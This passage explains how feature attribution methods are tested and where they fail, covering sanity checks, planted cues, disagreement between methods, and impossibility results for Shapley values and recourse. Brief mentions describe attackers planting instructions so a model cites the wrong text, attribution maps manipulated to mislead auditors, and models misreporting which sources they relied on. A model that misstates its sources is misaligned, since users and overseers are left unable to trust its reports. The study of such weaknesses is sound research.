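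Plain gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which maps the areas that raise the score in the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for a trained network as for a random one. Whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on whether one takes the signs of its scores into account. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost immediately.

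Later work weakened the case against the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from those for a random network. The original failure may have been partly due to the task, since a picture of a single object on a plain background leaves little else to highlight.

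Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise gets an excellent score on this test, because two random maps have nothing in common. They also explain that a faithful map should partly survive, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a stretch of grass, no later layer can use it, so its score should be low before and after randomisation. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on tests that covered parts of the picture.

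The result can also depend on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a medical image classifier with a built-in attribution map. The new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the old one, where 1 is a perfect match. But the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. Randomisation is useful for catching a method that ignores the model, but it shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

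### Planting a cue

The tests above all lack a known right answer. Researchers can create one by training a model to rely on a particular cue, then check whether the attribution finds it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this with text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real examples, and set each copy's label according to the tokens. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the order of two tokens determined it.

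To make sure that the classifier used the cue, the researchers trained one model on the mixture of real and altered examples and another on only the real ones, then tested both on altered examples. The first was right more than 99% of the time and the second 50%, which is chance. The first model's success must therefore have come from the cue, so a faithful method should rank the cue at the top.

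The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first, or in its top two for a pair, on short film reviews. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
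| Integrated Gradients, special token as baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 masks | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The best method for one model can be the worst for the other. Small changes in a method's settings also affected the results. For the ordered pair task on BERT, Integrated Gradients found 71% of the tokens with a mask token as the baseline, but only 14% with a padding token. On the same task, averaging a token's gradient values instead of using their overall size reduced the gradient method's score from 1.00 to about 0.42, probably because positive and negative values cancel out.

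These models are old and the cues are easy, so the ranking of methods is mainly of historical interest. The procedure is still useful because anyone can repeat it with their own model and the kind of cue they are worried about. Real classifiers learn such cues. For example, Bastings and colleagues mention sentiment classifiers that largely ignored a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

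For current language models, planted instructions like those in ContextCite's tests can serve a similar purpose. Such a test is fair only if the model followed the instruction, because otherwise there is no effect to attribute.

The same idea applies to a model's own account of what it used. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives a model a question along with a text that points to a certain answer, and asks whether it relied on the text. The paper counts an omission when the text influenced the answer but the model doesn't report using it, and a false attribution when the model reports using a text that had no influence. The overall score is one minus the average of the two error rates. A model that always denied using the text would have an omission rate of 100% and a false-attribution rate of 0%, for a score of 0.5. Asking a model for its sources takes little compute, but *TracLLM* (2025)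 found such citations unreliable, partly because an attacker can plant instructions that lead the model to cite the wrong text.

### When methods disagree

People who run several methods on the same prediction often get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about whether the top features were the same. Almost none compared the scores directly, because the scales differ between methods.

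Krishna and colleagues therefore measured agreement as the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. A stricter version also requires each shared feature to have the same rank. They compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on several types of data:

- **Tables:** On a network that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
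- **Text:** On a news classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- **Images:** LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top regions when both used the same superpixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers found more disagreement with more features and more complex models.

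Two attribution methods can disagree even when both are correct. In the bridge example, the top two passages by Shapley values are both different from the top two by leave-one-out, although both calculations are exact. Zhang and colleagues explain that eight common methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler one around the input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure approximation error, so they measure slightly different things.

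Practitioners rarely seem to choose a method by the question it answers. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition pick the explanation that seems most plausible to them, which may hide the strange behaviour they hoped to find.

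Fourteen participants had run into such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used their own rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to think that users can resolve the disagreements themselves.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models to increase agreement between attribution methods. This would spare users a difficult choice between conflicting results, but agreement doesn't prove that an attribution is faithful, because two methods can share a weakness. For example, leave-one-out and plain gradients can both miss duplicated evidence.

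### Whether attributions help people

A faithful attribution can still be of little use to its readers. A controlled study can test whether an attribution helps people by comparing their performance on a task with and without it. The task may be to predict what the model will do, notice when the model is wrong, or find a fault in the model.

In Yin and Neubig's study, contrastive explanations made people's guesses about GPT-2 only 4.2 percentage points more accurate than no explanation did. The study had just ten participants, so it is hard to know whether other people would benefit as much.

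Explanations can also do harm. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes. That study tested simple models, not attributions for complex ones, but a list of important words could create the same false confidence. Krishna and colleagues also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists understood interpretability tools poorly and could not use them effectively for debugging.

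Even when a method passes a planted-cue test, a developer may not be able to work out the model's rule from the attribution. If the cue is an ordered pair of tokens, the method may rank both at the top, but the developer still has to realise that their order matters. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could easily recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words.

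For some purposes, researchers can measure the benefit of an attribution method without asking anyone to interpret its scores. For example, using ContextCite to shorten prompts improved a model's answers. But better answers don't prove that the attributions were right, because a method could also improve answers by finding relevant text that the model had ignored the first time.

### A checklist

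| Test | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion curves | The top features hardly affect the output | The ranking starts with the wrong group of features but has the same area as a better one |
| Comparison with a random ranking | The test rewards something other than accurate scores | The ranking beats chance but is still poor |
| Removal with retraining | The top features contain little information about the label | The features predict the label, but the model relies on others |
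| Random weights or shuffled labels | The attribution ignores what the model has learned | The attribution is mostly noise |
| Planted cue | The method overlooks a feature that the model certainly uses | The method works for simple cues but not for subtler ones, or not for another model |
| Comparison of several methods | The result depends on the choice of method | All the methods share the same weakness |
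| Controlled study with users | The attribution does not help people with their task | The attribution helps with this task but misrepresents the model in other cases |

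## Questions that attribution scores cannot settle

Even a carefully tested attribution may not answer its user's question. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the bank model's score, and a hospital may want to know whether a classifier reacts to the watermark on an X-ray. Both questions concern how the output changes when the input changes a little. In general, a positive attribution for income does not imply that more income would help, and an attribution of zero for the watermark does not imply that the model ignores it, although people often make both inferences.

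### Same score, opposite behaviour

Suppose a model has a single feature x, the applicant has x = 2, and the baseline is x = 0. Completeness then leaves no choice about the attribution, which must equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. The four models below follow straight lines between the points in the table:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Attribution of x | If x rises a little |
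|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Output rises |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Output falls |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | Output rises |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Output rises |

x has the same attribution in Models 1 and 2, but raising x helps the applicant under Model 1 and harms them under Model 2. Models 1, 3 and 4 behave identically for x between 1.5 and 2.5, yet their attributions are positive, negative and zero. The attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, but the applicant cares only about what happens near x = 2.

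*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim) proves a general version of this result for methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviours under consideration with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

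Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with x near the input. Let p be their lowest chance of being right across all models where it rises, and q their lowest chance across all models where it falls. The theorem is that p + q can't exceed 1. Flipping a coin already reaches that limit (0.5 + 0.5), as does always answering "rising" (1 + 0), so no way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total than ignoring them.

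The proof uses the same construction as the table. It takes any local behaviour and any target value for the attribution, and builds a model that depends only on the feature in question. By linearity and completeness, the attribution is the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. Changing the model's slope outside the neighbourhood can bring this difference to the target. Doing this for a rising and a falling behaviour, with the same target, produces two models with the same attribution. Anyone who sees that attribution and answers "rising" with probability r is right about the first model with probability r and about the second with probability 1 − r.

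Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks. The simplest is finding out whether the output reacts to very small changes in a feature. Identifying a spurious feature, such as a watermark, requires knowing whether the output stays constant as the feature varies over some range. Recourse, where a person wants to change a decision, requires knowing at least whether to raise or lower a feature. They also cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is invalid because a feature with a Shapley value near zero can still affect the output, as in Model 4.

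The theorem does not directly cover passages that are either in a prompt or not, because there are no small changes to consider. Something similar can still happen. In the bridge example, passage A has the same Shapley value as a passage that always adds 0.25 to the answer's probability, yet deleting A changes nothing.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem concerns what can happen, but training may rarely produce such awkward models. A user who knows that the model is linear, for instance, can read the direction of change from the attribution.

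Failures are nevertheless common in some very simple families of models. Take f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the signs differ 25% to 50% of the time for a range of similar polynomials and baselines.

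They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attribution had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost always close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weak evidence about attributions to whole regions.

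The theorem does not apply to gradients because they are not complete. In the table, the gradient at x = 2 is 0.4 for Models 1, 3 and 4 and −0.4 for Model 2, which is what the applicant needs to know. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always detect whether a model reacts to small enough changes in a feature, but there is no such guarantee for larger changes. Leave-one-out and LIME are not complete either, so the theorem does not apply to them, but that doesn't make them reliable. Replacing one axiomatic method with another is also unlikely to help, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

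Nguyen argues that the theorem also doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on mixture-of-experts models, because the method isn't complete there. This is correct, but it doesn't help users, since losing completeness doesn't make the scores any better at predicting local behaviour. Nguyen's other observation seems more important. The theorem assumes that the user has already chosen a task, which takes some work with a generative model because the user must first decide which output to explain and what to hold fixed.

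### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task precisely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. If the applicant wants to know whether moving from x = 2 to x = 2.5 would help, running the model at those two values is enough. Model 1's output rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while Model 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

Broader questions take more runs. Suppose one wants to know whether the output is constant for inputs between 1.5 and 2.5 or differs somewhere by more than 0.1 from its value at 2. The output could spike between two tested points, so one needs a limit on how steep it can be. If the slope never exceeds 1 in either direction, the output can't change by more than 0.1 over a distance of 0.1. Five runs, at 1.6, 1.8, 2, 2.2 and 2.4, put every input in the range within 0.1 of a tested one. If all five outputs are equal, the output doesn't differ by more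 than 0.1 from its value at 2 anywhere in the range.

The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels, each of which may change by 5%, and ask whether the output can change by more than 1%, again with a slope limit of 1. By their formula, n random tests have a 1 − (1 − 0.4¹⁰)ⁿ chance of detecting such a change, so a 90% chance takes about 22,000 tests. This assumes that the largest change lies well inside the permitted range. If it lies in a corner, where all ten pixels have changed as much as they can, the region a test must hit is about a thousand times smaller, and about 22 million tests are needed.

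It takes far fewer model runs to answer a narrower question, such as whether the watermark as a whole affects the output. This takes two runs, one on the original image and one with the watermark replaced by plain background. Leave-one-out applies the same test to a passage in a prompt by removing it. The main practical limitation is access to the model. A bank can easily run its own model on altered applications, but an applicant who receives only a list of scores cannot.

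### When an irrelevant feature gets the credit

Shapley values can also conflict with a strict logical definition of relevance. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) consider sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that is subset-minimal, and irrelevant otherwise.

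Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The task is to explain the output of 1 in the last row. When x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. To compute the Shapley values, let v(S) be the average output over all rows that agree with the last row on the features in S. This gives 0.75 for no features, 1 for x₁ alone, 1.25 for x₂ alone and 1 for both. Adding x₁ first raises the average by 0.25 and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value, the mean of the two changes, is 0. Adding x₂ first raises the average by 0.5 and adding it second leaves it unchanged, so x₂ has a Shapley value of 0.25 and gets all the credit despite being irrelevant.

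Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. Across all the functions, this happened for about 10% of inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked above all the others for only 0.16%. Arbitrary functions may not resemble trained models, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output changes only gradually.

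Whether this is a flaw depends on what the scores are for. Shapley values divide up the difference between this output and the average output, here 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Someone who knew only that x₂ = 1 would expect a higher output than someone who knew nothing, so there is a case for crediting x₂ with part of that difference. The scores also satisfy every axiom. The dummy axiom doesn't apply to x₂, because x₂ changes the output when x₁ = 0.

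Huang and Marques-Silva reply by quoting an influential earlier paper on Shapley explanations, according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Most readers would expect this to cover x₂. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that the definition of relevance comes from logic-based abduction, which researchers have studied since the 1990s. The criticism seems right for someone who wants to know which feature to change or check for errors, because changing x₂ alone does not affect this output.

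The same group has since concluded that the problem is the score function, not Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) proposes several score functions to replace the average output. In the one based on logical sufficiency, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, v is 1 for x₁ alone and for both features together, and 0 otherwise, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of 1 and x₂ gets 0.

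The results on robust sufficiency show that checking such guarantees is very hard for large neural networks. The paper also proposes a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the problems with almost no loss of speed. Other researchers have borrowed different formulas from the study of voting power, a measure of how often a voter can decide the result.

For generated text, a repaired score also needs a threshold. In the bridge example, let v(S) be 1 if the answer's probability reaches the threshold when the model gets only the passages in S, and 0 otherwise:

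| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With a required probability of 0.8 for the answer, the scores identify C and D, which ordinary Shapley values fail to do. At 0.5, A and B rank first again because either is enough alone. The repair makes the scores easier to interpret, but the user still has to choose the required probability.

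### Recourse and robustness

People who want to change a decision need an explanation that shows which changes would help. They might also expect similar people to get similar explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can meet both demands for every model.

An attribution method is recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that is within the user's reach and achieves a sufficient improvement, whenever such a change exists. A method is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input, so that a very slight change in the input never makes them jump.

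The conflict appears even with f(x) = x². Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 3 and can move x by at most 2 in either direction. Moving right by 2 adds 4x + 4, which is enough if x is at least −0.25. Moving left by 2 adds 4 − 4x, which is enough if x is at most 0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. An attribution of zero gives the user no direction to move, even though either direction would work at that point.

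Existing methods fail in one way or the other. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function, so a user at x = 0 gets a score of zero and learns nothing. A method that always points to the nearest acceptable input avoids zeros, but it has to jump from one direction to the other. Fokkema and colleagues also tested a program that rejected profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, the gradient-based methods gave every pixel a score of zero, although darkening the background would have fixed the contrast.

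Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, since an explanation meant for recourse is of little use if it doesn't provide recourse. Listing all the useful directions instead of just one can reduce the conflict, because users on either side of zero could then get nearly the same list. The conflict disappears if the inputs with an acceptable outcome form a convex set, as they do for a linear classifier, because the nearest acceptable input is then always unique and changes smoothly with the user's input. For most neural networks, this set is not guaranteed to be convex.

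The result concerns only failures near points where the best direction switches, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues can apply at any input. Unlike their theorem, however, the result covers every attribution method, including those that satisfy neither completeness nor linearity.

Robustness has uses besides fairness to similar people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that an attacker can produce almost any attribution map while hardly changing the prediction. Anyone who uses attributions to audit a model would want to rule that out, even if it meant giving up some recourse.

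### Credit within a model and causes in the world

An attribution describes how a model produces its output, so even a perfect one supports claims only about the model. Suppose a hospital's model predicts heart disease partly from whether a patient takes blood-pressure tablets, because people at risk take them more often. The tablets may correctly receive a high positive score. If a patient stopped taking them, the predicted risk would fall, but the actual risk would probably rise.

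Recourse poses a similar difficulty because people can rarely change one feature without changing others. Suppose a bank's score is twice the applicant's income, in suitable units, plus the number of years in their current job. Raising income by 1 adds 2 points. But an applicant who gets the higher income by changing jobs, and loses three years of seniority, ends up a point lower. Fokkema and colleagues mention "consequential recommendations", which use a causal model to work out how an action affects all the features. That causal model has to come from knowledge about jobs and incomes, because the attribution doesn't contain it.

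Correlated features make it even riskier to draw conclusions about the world from attribution scores. If two columns contain nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely on the first and another equally accurate model on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then put a different column first for each, so it can't be stable across models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking can be faithful, stable, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The paper's proof is four lines long and was checked with the proof assistant Lean. Declaring the two columns tied avoids the contradiction.

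For text, attribution scores can show which passages led a model to an answer, but not whether the answer is true. Passages C and D may lead a model to write that a bridge opened in 1932, and deleting them may make that answer less likely. If C gives the wrong date for the start of construction, the attribution is still correct even though the opening year is wrong. Finding the error requires another source on the bridge's history.
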